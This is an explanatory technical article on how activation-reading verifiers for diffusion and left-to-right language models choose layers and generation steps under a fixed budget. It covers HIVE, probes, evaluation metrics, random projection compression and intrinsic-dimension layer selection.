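# Choosing which layers and generation steps a verifier reads under a fixed budget: learned selection and simple rules

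## What a verifier reads inside a model

A verifier is a model that scores another model's output, usually by estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong. Developers use verifiers to flag doubtful answers or to pick the best of several attempts at the same problem. Most verifiers read only the text. But a language model also computes intermediate values as it writes, and these often contain evidence about whether the answer is correct. A verifier with access to these values can use a little of that evidence. One short answer provides a thousand or more places to read from, and a practical verifier reads perhaps one or two dozen, so a person or a trained component has to choose which.

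In *HIVE*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) built a system of this kind for short factual questions. Their verifier reads 16 places. Most of what follows uses the sizes of their two test models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B.

### Layers, positions and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and passes a revised vector to the next layer. An activation, which many papers call a hidden state, is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token position. LLaDA-8B, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

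After the top layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary (126,464 tokens in LLaDA) and picks one. The text shows only the chosen token. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the text is the same whether the probabilities were 99% for Sydney and 1% for Canberra or 51% and 49%, but the activations differ. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLUE* that early layers stay close to the words and their meanings, while late layers align with the output probabilities and so reflect the model's confidence.

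The prompt, the generator's weights and any random draws made during generation determine the activations, so a verifier that could rerun the generator could recompute them all. Reading them is still useful because the verifier is usually a different model, often a much smaller one, and would otherwise have to infer from the text what the generator had already computed.

Liang and colleagues tested a very simple classifier based on the difference between a model's activations at the start and end of its written reasoning. They computed this difference at every layer and averaged it separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions. The classifier labels a new solution correct if its difference is closer to the average for correct solutions. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to AIME 2024 competition problems, it was right 80.9% of the time, against 58.6% for GPT-4o reading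 the final answer text. With a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81.1% and 80.1%, and GPT-4o caught more of the wrong solutions. The comparison somewhat favours the activations, because the classifier used 20,000 labelled solutions while GPT-4o was used off the shelf. Activations clearly carry information about correctness, but how much they add depends on the model generating the solutions and on how good the competing text reader is.

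### What counts as a step

Most language models write from left to right. They break the probability of a text $x$ of $N$ tokens into a chain of next-token predictions,

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{n=2}^{N} p(x^n \mid x^1,\dots,x^{n-1}),$$

and each generation step adds one token. An activation at a given position depends only on that position and the ones before it, so nothing the model writes later alters it. Position and step therefore amount to the same thing, and two numbers, layer and token, are enough to locate an activation.

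Diffusion language models instead start from an answer made up entirely of masks and fill it in over a series of denoising steps. At each step the model predicts a token for every masked position at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, gives the simplest rule for which positions stay masked. Time runs from 1 (all masked) down to 0 (finished). In a step from time $t$ to a smaller time $s$, a masked token stays masked with probability $s/t$ and otherwise becomes a real token, while tokens already filled in don't change. With 32 equal steps, the first fills about 1/32 of the answer and the last fills whatever remains. Nie and colleagues also use a less random version, which keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest again.

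A denoising step may change the model's provisional guess at many positions while settling only one or two of them. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that LLaDA processes the full sequence again at every step because each position can draw on text to its left and right. In a left-to-right model with 32 layers, the word "Sydney" in a finished answer has 32 activations, one per layer. In a diffusion model with 32 layers and 32 steps, its position has 1,024, including those from steps when the position was still blank. Locating one of them requires its step, layer and position.

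What a given token position or generation step represents depends on the generator. Conventional diffusion models predict each masked token at its own position. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model that started from the weights of a left-to-right model, Qwen2.5-7B, and still uses the activation at position $i$ to predict the token at position $i+1$. A verifier looking for the evidence behind "Sydney" in Dream should therefore read one position to the left. Nie and colleagues also describe a mode that divides the answer into blocks and finishes them from left to right. Late steps in that mode mostly concern the end of the answer, whereas in the ordinary mode they concern the tokens predicted with the least confidence.

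### The candidate grid

A layer-step pair is a layer and a generation step that together specify one place to read from. For example, an imaginary three-layer diffusion model writes the four tokens "It is Sydney ." in four steps, settling one token per step. A square stands for a mask.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text going in | □ □ □ □ | □ □ Sydney □ | □ is Sydney □ | It is Sydney □ |
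| Layer 3 | (3,1) | (3,2) | (3,3) | (3,4) |
| Layer 2 | (2,1) | (2,2) | (2,3) | (2,4) |
| Layer 1 | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,4) |

The twelve pairs form the candidate grid, the set from which a selection may be made. In this example, the model generates the wrong city in step 1. A verifier that reads only step 4 gets activations computed when "Sydney" was already part of the input. Those activations may or may not still show that "Canberra" was a close alternative. This is an empirical question, and it is the reason for allowing a choice of steps.

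Real grids are larger. Zhao and colleagues ran the 28-layer Dream-7B for 64 steps, which gives 1,792 layer-step pairs, and the 32-layer LLaDA-8B for 32 steps, which gives 1,024. Each pair contains one activation vector per token position, so a 32-token LLaDA answer produces 32,768 vectors, or about 134 million numbers, not counting the question. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of steps (fewer steps give faster but usually worse answers), so running Dream-7B for 16 steps would give only 448 pairs.

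Before any learning starts, Zhao and colleagues use a fixed rule to limit HIVE's choices to the last eight steps. This leaves 8 × 28 = 224 candidates for Dream and 8 × 32 = 256 for LLaDA. For Dream, the rule removes seven eighths of the grid.

### Probes and language-model verifiers

The simplest device that can read an activation is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. In its plainest form it multiplies the activation $h$ by a learned vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

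$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

A probe can serve as a verifier on its own without taking the text as input. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a somewhat larger verifier of the same kind, a network of about 2 million parameters that takes in one activation from the end of each reasoning step (a passage of written reasoning, not a generation step).

A language-model verifier that takes activations as extra input is a heavier machine. HIVE's is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary left-to-right model, which receives the question and the answer as text. A small encoder converts the activations from each selected layer-step pair into a vector of the size the verifier uses for its own tokens. The 16 resulting vectors go in front of the text, and the verifier processes them as though they were 16 additional tokens. It then writes out a verdict, 0 for wrong or 1 for right. Since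 a bare verdict cannot rank answers by how doubtful they are, Zhao and colleagues take the score from the two numbers, $z_0$ and $z_1$, that the verifier assigns to the two digits just before it writes one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}.$$

A high score means the answer is suspect. Selection matters more for a probe, whose accuracy depends entirely on the activations it gets, than for a language-model verifier, which can rely on the text when the selection is poor.

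### Measuring a verifier with AUROC and AUPRC

Suppose a verifier has scored five answers, three wrong and two right.

| Answer | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | wrong |
| E | 0.2 | right |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong answers and two right ones make 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in four of them (A over B, A over E, C over E, D over E), so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 67%, compared with an average of 50% for random scores.

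AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how large a share of the answers flagged as suspect are actually wrong. The usual estimate goes down the table from the top and, at each wrong answer, takes the share of answers so far that are wrong (1/1 at A, 2/3 at C, 3/4 at D). The average of these shares is 81%. If there were ten copies of each right answer, with unchanged scores, the AUROC would still be 67%, but the shares would become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the AUPRC would drop to 47%. It would drop because wrong answers were rarer, even though the verifier was no worse.

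HIVE's results treat wrong answers as the class to find. Across its six combinations of model and question set, between 61% and 83% of answers are wrong, and a score no better than chance has an AUPRC roughly equal to that share. For example, 64.26% of LLaDA's answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, are wrong, and the perplexity baseline (a measure of how improbable the model finds its own answer) reaches an AUROC of 50.42% and an AUPRC of 64.29%. An AUPRC in the nineties is therefore less impressive than it looks, and AUROC is safer to compare across datasets.

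AUROC can mislead when a test pools answers to many questions, because a verifier can score well by recognizing hard questions even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Li and Zhu avoid this by computing AUROC within each problem and then averaging. In one of their comparisons, a text-only verifier scored 0.519 on this measure, barely above chance and substantially below every version that read activations. However, a much larger text-based verifier, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed Li and Zhu's own verifier on the harder mathematics benchmarks.

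Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of inputs, using Dream-7B on TriviaQA. A probe on the selected activations alone reached an AUROC of 84.77%. Qwen, reading only the text, reached 76.39% without training for the task and 88.54% with it. The trained verifier reached 92.36% when given both text and activations. The activations alone were therefore a weaker source than text read by a trained verifier, but adding them to the text raised AUROC by almost four points. These results come from single training runs, and the correctness labels came largely from the same Qwen model that served as verifier. That overlap could inflate both trained verifiers' scores relative to the probe's, but it does not obviously explain the gap between the two verifiers.

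### The selection problem

Write $G$ for the candidate grid and $K$ for the budget, the number of layer-step pairs that may go to the verifier. (What a unit of budget costs in computation or memory is a separate matter.) For any subset $S$ of the grid, let $v_S$ be the score from a verifier trained to read the activations at the places in $S$. With $w$ a random wrong answer and $r$ a random right one, the problem is to find

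$$\max_{S\subseteq G,\ |S|\le K}\ \Pr\left[v_S(w) > v_S(r)\right].$$

The probability is the expected AUROC on new answers, and any other measure of expected performance could replace it. As written, the formula describes static selection, which uses one set of reading places for every input. In per-input selection, $S$ is a function of the activations, so the verifier may read different layers and steps for two answers from the same model.

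For the small grid above and a budget of two, there are 66 possible pairs of places, and one could try them all. The number of ways to choose 16 places from 224 is

$$\binom{224}{16} = \frac{224!}{16!\,208!} \approx 1.1\times 10^{24}.$$

At a million subsets per second, the search would take about 35 billion years. Dream's full grid of 1,792 pairs offers about $5\times10^{38}$ choices. The real rate would be far lower than a million per second, because testing one subset fairly means training a verifier to read it. That training took Zhao and colleagues 20 to 90 hours on a single high-end GPU for each combination of model and question set.

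One shortcut is to score each place separately and keep the best 16. This takes only 224 trials, but neighbouring layers may hold nearly the same information, so the 16 places together may add little beyond the first. Adding places one at a time, each chosen to help most given those already in the set, avoids some of that duplication but takes 3,464 trials. That is practical with a quick probe but not with a 7-billion-parameter verifier, where 20 hours a trial adds up to almost eight years of GPU time. In practice, people therefore fix the places in advance by a simple rule, try a short list of options on held-out data, or, as in HIVE, train a small network to score all the candidates and pass the top 16 to the verifier.

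## Deciding what the budget limits

Checking an answer with activations uses resources at four stages. The system has to capture the activations as the generator runs, because a generator normally discards them. It may then have to store them in memory or on disk. If a trained selector chooses among them, running it takes time. Finally, the verifier has to process whatever it receives. A "fixed budget" can limit resource use at any of these stages, and a rule that reduces it at one may leave the others unchanged. HIVE's budget of 16 layer-step pairs limits what reaches the verifier.

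### What each kind of rule saves

A fixed rule sets which layers and steps to read before generation starts. To read layer 20 at the last four steps, the system copies activations from only those four places. A random draw works the same way because it doesn't depend on the activations. A per-input selector compares activations, so the system must capture every candidate before it can discard most of them. With a held-out search, developers capture the whole grid during the search but only the winning places afterwards.

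For HIVE's 224 Dream candidates and a budget of 16, this gives:

| Rule | Pairs captured per answer | Selector needed | Pairs sent to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or random places | 16 | no | 16 |
| Places found by held-out search | 16 (224 during the search) | no | 16 |
| Places chosen for each input | 224 | yes | 16 |
| No selection | 224 | no | 224 |

Two rules with the same K can therefore differ 14-fold in how much they capture. How much this matters depends on the resources capture requires.

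### Where HIVE's time goes

Zhao and colleagues timed HIVE on 100 of Dream's TriviaQA answers, one at a time on a single H100 GPU.

| Pipeline | Mean time per answer | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dream alone | 1,284 ms | 23.7 GB |
| Dream and a text-only verifier | 2,465 ms | 42.6 GB |
| Full HIVE | 3,241 ms | 47.5 GB |

Capture added 126 ms, or 9.81%, to the time Dream took to write an answer. The selector took 8 ms and HIVE's verifier took 1,730 ms. Replacing the selector with 16 fixed places would save at most the 134 ms that capture and selection take together, about 4% of the total time. At this scale, saving time is a weak reason to prefer a fixed rule, and the choice should depend on accuracy.

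HIVE takes 776 ms longer than the text-only pipeline, mostly because its verifier is slower. The output format is a more likely cause than the 16 extra vectors, which add little time because the verifier processes its whole input in parallel. HIVE's verifier writes a structured record with a verdict, an error type, a copy of the list of 16 selected pairs and a one-sentence rationale. The list, which the text-only verifier doesn't have to write, probably takes about 100 tokens, and the verifier generates them one at a time.

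The score comes from the verdict at the start of the record, so the copied list can't affect it. A developer who only wants the score could stop the verifier after the verdict, which would probably make both pipelines much faster. Capture would then account for a larger share of the total time.

The format also rules out a much larger K, because a list of all 224 candidates would take well over 1,000 tokens and Zhao and colleagues cap the verifier's output at 256. Without the list, 224 extra vectors would add only modestly to the input of a 7-billion-parameter model. The reason for passing on only 16 would then have to be that the verifier learns better from a short selection and so becomes more accurate, not that a short selection saves compute.

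### Storage and random projection

Storage matters mostly in training, when the developer needs activations from tens of thousands of answers. For each layer-step pair, Zhao and colleagues keep the activation at the last position of the answer and at up to 16 positions whose tokens have just changed. They compress each activation to 64 numbers of two bytes each. With eight steps, 28 layers and 17 positions, one Dream answer takes

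$$8 \times 28 \times 17 \times 64 \times 2 = 487{,}424 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 0.49 MB. The verifier needs far less. For each of the 16 selected pairs it receives one compressed vector for the last position and one for the average of the changed positions, which comes to $16 \times 2 \times 64 \times 2 = 4{,}096$ bytes, about 4 KB.

Much of the 0.49 MB is probably padding. The files reserve 17 slots per pair, but a 32-token answer written over 64 steps settles only one token every two steps on average. The selector uses only the two vectors per pair that the verifier uses, so storing just those would cut the total to about 57 KB.

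The compression is a random projection that Li and Li described in *OPORP* (2023). It shuffles the numbers in a vector, flips the signs of about half of them at random, splits the result into equal bins and sums each bin. For example, it might shuffle (3, 1, −2, 4) into (−2, 3, 4, 1) and flip the two middle signs to get (−2, −3, −4, 1). With two bins, the compressed vector is (−5, −3). Each LLaDA activation vector has 4,096 numbers, so each of the 64 stored numbers is a signed sum of 64 originals. Zhao and colleagues draw the shuffle and the signs once per layer and reuse them for every answer, step and position.

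Such a crude procedure works because the errors tend to cancel. Take two vectors $u$ and $v$, and let $x_j$ and $y_j$ be their sums in bin $B_j$. If $r_i$ is the random sign, +1 or −1, for coordinate $i$, then

$$x_j y_j = \sum_{i\in B_j} u_i v_i \;+\; \sum_{\substack{i,i'\in B_j\\ i\neq i'}} r_i r_{i'}\, u_i v_{i'}.$$

The first sum is this bin's share of the true inner product of $u$ and $v$. The second sum averages to zero over the random signs, because $r_i r_{i'}$ is as likely to be −1 as +1. Adding up the bins gives the right inner product on average, so vectors that were similar before compression tend to stay similar.

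Li and Li also worked out the size of the error. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors of length $D$, and the method reduces them to $k$ numbers and rescales them to unit length, the variance of the estimated similarity is approximately at most

$$\frac{D-k}{D-1}\cdot\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{k}.$$

With $D = 4{,}096$ and $k = 64$, the standard deviation is at most about 0.12 for unrelated vectors and 0.02 for vectors with a similarity of 0.9. This is a 64-fold reduction, compared with the fourfold reduction Li and Li give as a common practical case. The first fraction therefore lowers the variance by less than 2%, rather than the 25% in their case.

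Compression reduces the storage for LLaDA's 69,862 TriviaQA answers from 2.5 TB to about 39 GB. The method also needs only one sign and one shuffled position per coordinate, whereas an ordinary random projection would use a 4,096 × 64 matrix for each layer. But the guarantee covers overall similarity. Evidence that an answer is wrong could be a small component of the activation, and the noise could hide it. HIVE's gain over text alone means that some useful evidence survives, but all the reported experiments use 64 numbers, so they don't measure how much is lost.

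### The cut before selection

HIVE's largest cut comes from the fixed rule that keeps only the last eight steps. This rule drops 1,568 of Dream's layer-step pairs, and the selector then drops another 208. For LLaDA, the rule drops 768 pairs and the selector drops another 240.

The fixed rule of reading only the last eight steps keeps capture time and storage low. If capture time grows in proportion to the number of steps, reading all 64 of Dream's steps would take about a second per answer and lengthen generation by almost 80%. Storage would rise from 0.49 MB to 3.9 MB. The rule is also easy to apply to Dream, because the developer sets the number of steps in advance and knows when the last eight begin. A left-to-right model can stop at any token, so a system reading its last eight steps would need a buffer that keeps overwriting older activations.

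The drawback is that training can't recover evidence from the first 56 steps. The learned selector may choose well among the last eight steps, but its results don't show whether those were the right eight to keep. Testing that would require capturing earlier steps for at least a sample of answers.

### Probes that run during serving

Verification can take far less compute without a second language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read the activations for every token of the prompt at one fixed layer, halfway through the model. Gemini computes these activations anyway to respond, so the only extra computation is running the probe. They estimate that this takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model would need for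 the same job.

The selected probe was also fairly accurate, with a weighted error rate of 2.64% against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. The weighting penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. A combination of the two, in which the probe decides clear cases and Flash decides uncertain ones, had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The budget in this design limits how many requests get an expensive check, whereas HIVE's budget limits how much the verifier reads about each answer.

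Storage was still a problem in training. Some prompts ran to a million tokens, and even one layer's activations for the whole dataset would not fit in the accelerators' memory. Reading more layers would have increased the storage proportionally. Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues mostly avoided these problems by training on short prompts and designing probes that respond to the highest-scoring stretch of a text, so that a long harmless passage can't dilute a short harmful one. An attention probe trained on long prompts reached 2.38%, only slightly better than the selected probe's 2.64%.

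### Stopping the generator early

Reading a fixed layer can also save time in the generator. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri et al., 2026) introduces VHS, a verifier for systems that generate several images from a prompt and keep the best. The usual verifier encodes each finished image with a vision model called CLIP, then uses a small language model to judge whether the image matches the prompt. VHS instead gives the language model the activations from layer 7 of SANA-Sprint, a 20-layer image generator that makes an image in a single step. The generator can stop at that layer for every candidate and finish only the winner. A selector that compares all the layers for each input would lose this saving, because the generator would have to run every layer first.

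Generating and scoring one candidate took 102 ms with VHS and 277 ms with the usual verifier, a reduction of 63.3%. Total time fell by less, presumably because the system still had to finish the selected image. The reduction was about a third with two candidates and 54% with six.

Bucciarelli and colleagues then gave both verifiers the same amount of time and measured accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images show the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Without a verifier, SANA-Sprint scored 71.6%.

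| Time allowed | Usual verifier | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (best of 2) | 78.1% (best of 4) |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (best of 4) | 80.5% (best of 9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (best of 6) | 80.9% (best of 15) |

VHS beat the usual verifier at every time limit, though its lead shrank as the limit rose. But with four candidates each, the usual verifier scored 78.8% and VHS 78.1%. VHS was slightly worse when both verifiers processed the same number of images, and it won under a time limit because it could process more of them. Which verifier came out ahead would therefore depend on whether the comparison fixed the number of candidates or the time.

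On a second generator, PixArt-α-DMD, VHS cut the time per candidate from 145 ms to 76 ms, but the scores were nearly tied, with VHS ahead at three of five time limits and behind at two. Bucciarelli and colleagues also tried passing the generator's final compressed output to the language model without converting it to pixels. On PixArt this took 165 ms, longer than converting to pixels first, because the compressed output gave the language model many more tokens to process.

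The result on SANA-Sprint also depended heavily on the layer. With 1,100 ms allowed, VHS scored 80.5% using layer 7, but 77.7% using layer 5 and 78.3% using layer 9, both below the usual verifier's 78.8%. Bucciarelli and colleagues attribute the lower score with layer 9 to the fact that it takes longer to read, which leaves time for fewer candidates. Their timings make this doubtful. Reading SANA-Sprint's final output took only 36 ms longer per candidate than reading layer 7, or about 3 ms for each extra layer, so moving to layer 9 should mean losing at most one candidate out of nine. The layers' contents, or chance differences between training runs, probably explain more of the gap. Bucciarelli and colleagues also compared the layers on GenEval itself, which favours whichever layer happened to do best there.

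## Choosing layers: fixed depths, label-free criteria and held-out scores

The selection problem is simpler for left-to-right models. If the verifier reads only one token position, usually the last token of the answer, the candidate grid has just one place per layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a typical model in these studies, has 32 layers. A probe takes seconds to train, so researchers can try every layer and measure how much worse a simpler rule does than the oracle layer, the one that performs best on the evaluation data.

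### Last, middle and evenly spaced layers

The rules that take the least compute fix the layer by its depth. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares several of them on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model read prompts from three datasets, each followed by a factual or hallucinated (fluent but false or unsupported) answer. A separate probe for each layer learned to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The figures are AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance is 0.5.

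| Layer read | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Halfway | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 |
| Random | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
| Oracle | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 |

The last layer did worse than a random one on two of the three datasets. The middle layer was the best fixed choice on all three, averaging 0.941 compared with 0.952 for the oracle layer. The difference between the middle and oracle layers was not statistically significant in three of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

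Middle layers are not a safe default for every task, though. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) scanned every layer of two small, older models for evidence of bias in text. The best layer was the first or second in five of eight combinations. It was never the last, which scored between 0.9 and 6.0 AUROC points below the best.

People mostly use evenly spaced layers to shorten a search. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies that tried only every fourth or fifth layer of a 32-layer model. Lee and colleagues instead read three spaced layers at once. They joined the activations from one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way up the model into one long vector and trained a single probe on it. Its AUROC was 0.870, lower than that of any of the three layers alone. The long vector contains everything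 the separate layers contain, so the loss must come from the training, in which the probe had three times as many weights to learn from the same number of examples. A verifier's accuracy at a given K therefore depends on how it combines the layers as well as on which ones it reads.

### Choosing a layer from the shape of its activations

Wang and colleagues looked for a criterion for picking a good layer without labels. Their models generated their own answers on five question-answering and two summarization datasets. The researchers trained a small neural-network probe at each layer on up to 9,000 labelled answers, used each criterion to choose a layer, and recorded that layer's AUROC on separate test data.

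They took several criteria from earlier work. RankMe estimates how many directions the activations at a layer use. It takes their singular values (roughly, the spread of the data along each of its main directions), converts them into shares $p_k$ that add up to one, and computes

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Two equal directions give a value of 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.38. This criterion picks the layer with the highest value. The curvature criterion treats the activations at successive tokens as points on a path, averages the angles of the turns, and picks the layer with the straightest path.

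Wang and colleagues also tested three criteria that need labels. The first selects the layer whose probe has the lowest validation loss, which is the error penalty on held-out answers. The other two, relative gradient norm and signal-to-noise ratio, use the gradient, which gives the change in the probe's weights that would reduce that loss fastest. Earlier work had used these two to decide which layers of a model to fine-tune.

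#### Intrinsic dimension

Their own method starts from intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set of points. For example, two numbers can give any position on a sheet of paper, even if the sheet is crumpled in three-dimensional space. Similarly, activations of 4,096 numbers lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of language models. The peak was much lower for random text and absent in untrained models. It also came roughly where activations became useful for other language tasks, so it was a plausible guide to where a probe would work.

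Wang and colleagues estimate the dimension with TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point $i$, it takes the distance $r_{i,1}$ to the nearest other point and the distance $r_{i,2}$ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, and it follows that

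$$\Pr(\mu > m) = m^{-d}.$$

In one dimension, the second neighbour has a 50% chance of being more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, the chance is about one in a thousand. Distance ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension. The density of the points doesn't affect these ratios, as long as it stays roughly constant over the distance to the second neighbour.

Half of the ratios lie above the median $m$, so $m^{-d} = 1/2$ and

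$$d = \frac{\log 2}{\log m}.$$

A median ratio of 1.06 gives about 12 dimensions, and a median of 1.04 gives about 18. The full method uses every ratio to fit a straight line to $-\log(1-F(\mu_i))$ against $\log \mu_i$, where $F(\mu_i)$ is the share of ratios no larger than $\mu_i$, and takes the slope as the dimension estimate (*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, 2026). *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the methods that treat the data as locally flat.

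#### The first effective peak

Wang and colleagues' criterion, the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), selects the layer at the first peak in intrinsic dimension and is designed to skip small bumps on the way up to it. They found that on several datasets, choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension picks one close to the output, because the curve often has two peaks and the later one tends to be higher. They suggest that the first peak reflects meaning, while the second reflects word-level detail that returns as the model prepares to predict the next token.

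The rule has one setting, a horizon $w$. It discards a peak at layer $\ell$ if the dimension rises at every layer from $\ell+1$ to $\ell+w$ and ends higher than it was at $\ell$. Near the top of the model, the window stops at the last layer. FEPoID selects the earliest remaining peak, or the shallowest peak if none remains.

An invented 12-layer model shows how this works with $w=3$.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
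|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 16 |

The curve has peaks at layers 2, 6 and 11. After layer 2, the dimension climbs from 8 to 10 to 12, which is above 9, so the rule discards that peak. The dimension falls after layer 6, so the rule keeps that peak and FEPoID selects it. Picking the highest dimension would have given layer 11. With $w=7$, FEPoID would have selected layer 2, because the dimension doesn't rise at every layer between 3 and 9. A longer horizon makes the rule less strict, because it requires more consecutive rises before discarding a peak. Wang and colleagues used $w=7$ for most models and $w=3$ for the smallest, and report that the results on real curves changed little over a wide range of $w$.

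#### How the criteria compare

The table gives mean AUROC for the two main models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Criterion | Uses labels | Questions, LLaMA | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, LLaMA | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | no | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Curvature | no | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest dimension | no | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
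| Gradient norm | yes | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | yes | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
| Validation loss | yes | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| FEPoID | no | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

The layer FEPoID chose also beat the last layer on average and was usually the oracle layer or close to it. In a separate test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues used logistic regression to compare the chosen layer with the three layers on either side of it. The chosen layer had the highest AUROC of the seven on three question-answering datasets and was within 0.002 of the highest on the other two.

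On questions, FEPoID has little advantage over validation loss. It leads by 0.0003 on LLaMA and 0.007 on Mistral, and trails by 0.004 on the 1-billion-parameter model. When Wang and colleagues read from the end of the answer's first sentence, both criteria's scores rose to 0.875 on LLaMA. On summaries, FEPoID has a clearer lead, by 0.017 and 0.060, although LLaMA's scores there are all fairly close to chance.

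Choosing a layer without labels is also a limited advantage, because training the probe requires labelled answers anyway. FEPoID does save computing time. It took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, compared with 30 seconds to train a probe at each layer and measure its validation loss. The saving would matter if every trial required training a 7-billion-parameter verifier, but a developer could then also use a quick probe to choose the layer.

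Two features of the comparison favour FEPoID. Wang and colleagues devised the rule after examining dimension curves on the same question-answering benchmarks they used to test it. And the labelled alternative selected layers by validation loss rather than validation AUROC. An overconfident probe can have a high loss and still rank answers well, so choosing by AUROC might have done better.

The other label-free criteria have more basic problems. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses an entropy measure similar to RankMe to choose layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. In Llama-3.1-8B the entropy was high at the first layer and peaked again around layer 27, so the paper also requires the chosen layer to lie past the middle of the model. It also notes that scores for single layers don't readily show which layers make a good set, which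 is a problem whenever the budget allows more than one layer.

### Scoring every layer on held-out data

A developer with labelled answers can score each layer directly using five-fold cross-validation. The developer splits the answers into five parts. For each layer, the developer trains a probe on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The developer then chooses the layer with the best average score.

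*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for all 32 layers of a model. It scores layers by AUROC because AUROC is also the final measure, and it keeps both members of a matched pair of examples in the same fold so that no probe is trained on one example and tested on its near-copy.

When each trial is slow, a developer can try fewer layers with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results from layers already tried to choose the next one. Liang and Wang (2025) do this in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. It could help with verifiers that take a day to train, but it makes little sense for a sweep that takes half a minute.

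#### How much the oracle layer flatters a result

As with VHS, choosing the layer on the test data favours whichever layer scores well there by chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve evenly spaced layers per model and found that the peak accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than the accuracy of a layer chosen on held-out data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models of brain recordings, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer chosen on the test data seemed to beat the model's output, but one chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output.

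Luck affects the choice of layer most when many layers are about equally good. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found similar scores across a broad range of layers in a 4-billion-parameter model. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.726, with an interval from 0.708 to 0.745 that overlapped those of most of its neighbours. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 0.009. With ten equally good layers and independent errors, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 1.54 standard errors on average, or 0.014. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the probes are all scored on the same answers and their errors tend to be correlated.

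A plateau also means that choosing the wrong layer does little harm to performance. In *TRACE* (2026), which detects harmful responses, the layers chosen by cross-validation performed within 0.25 percentage points of the best available.

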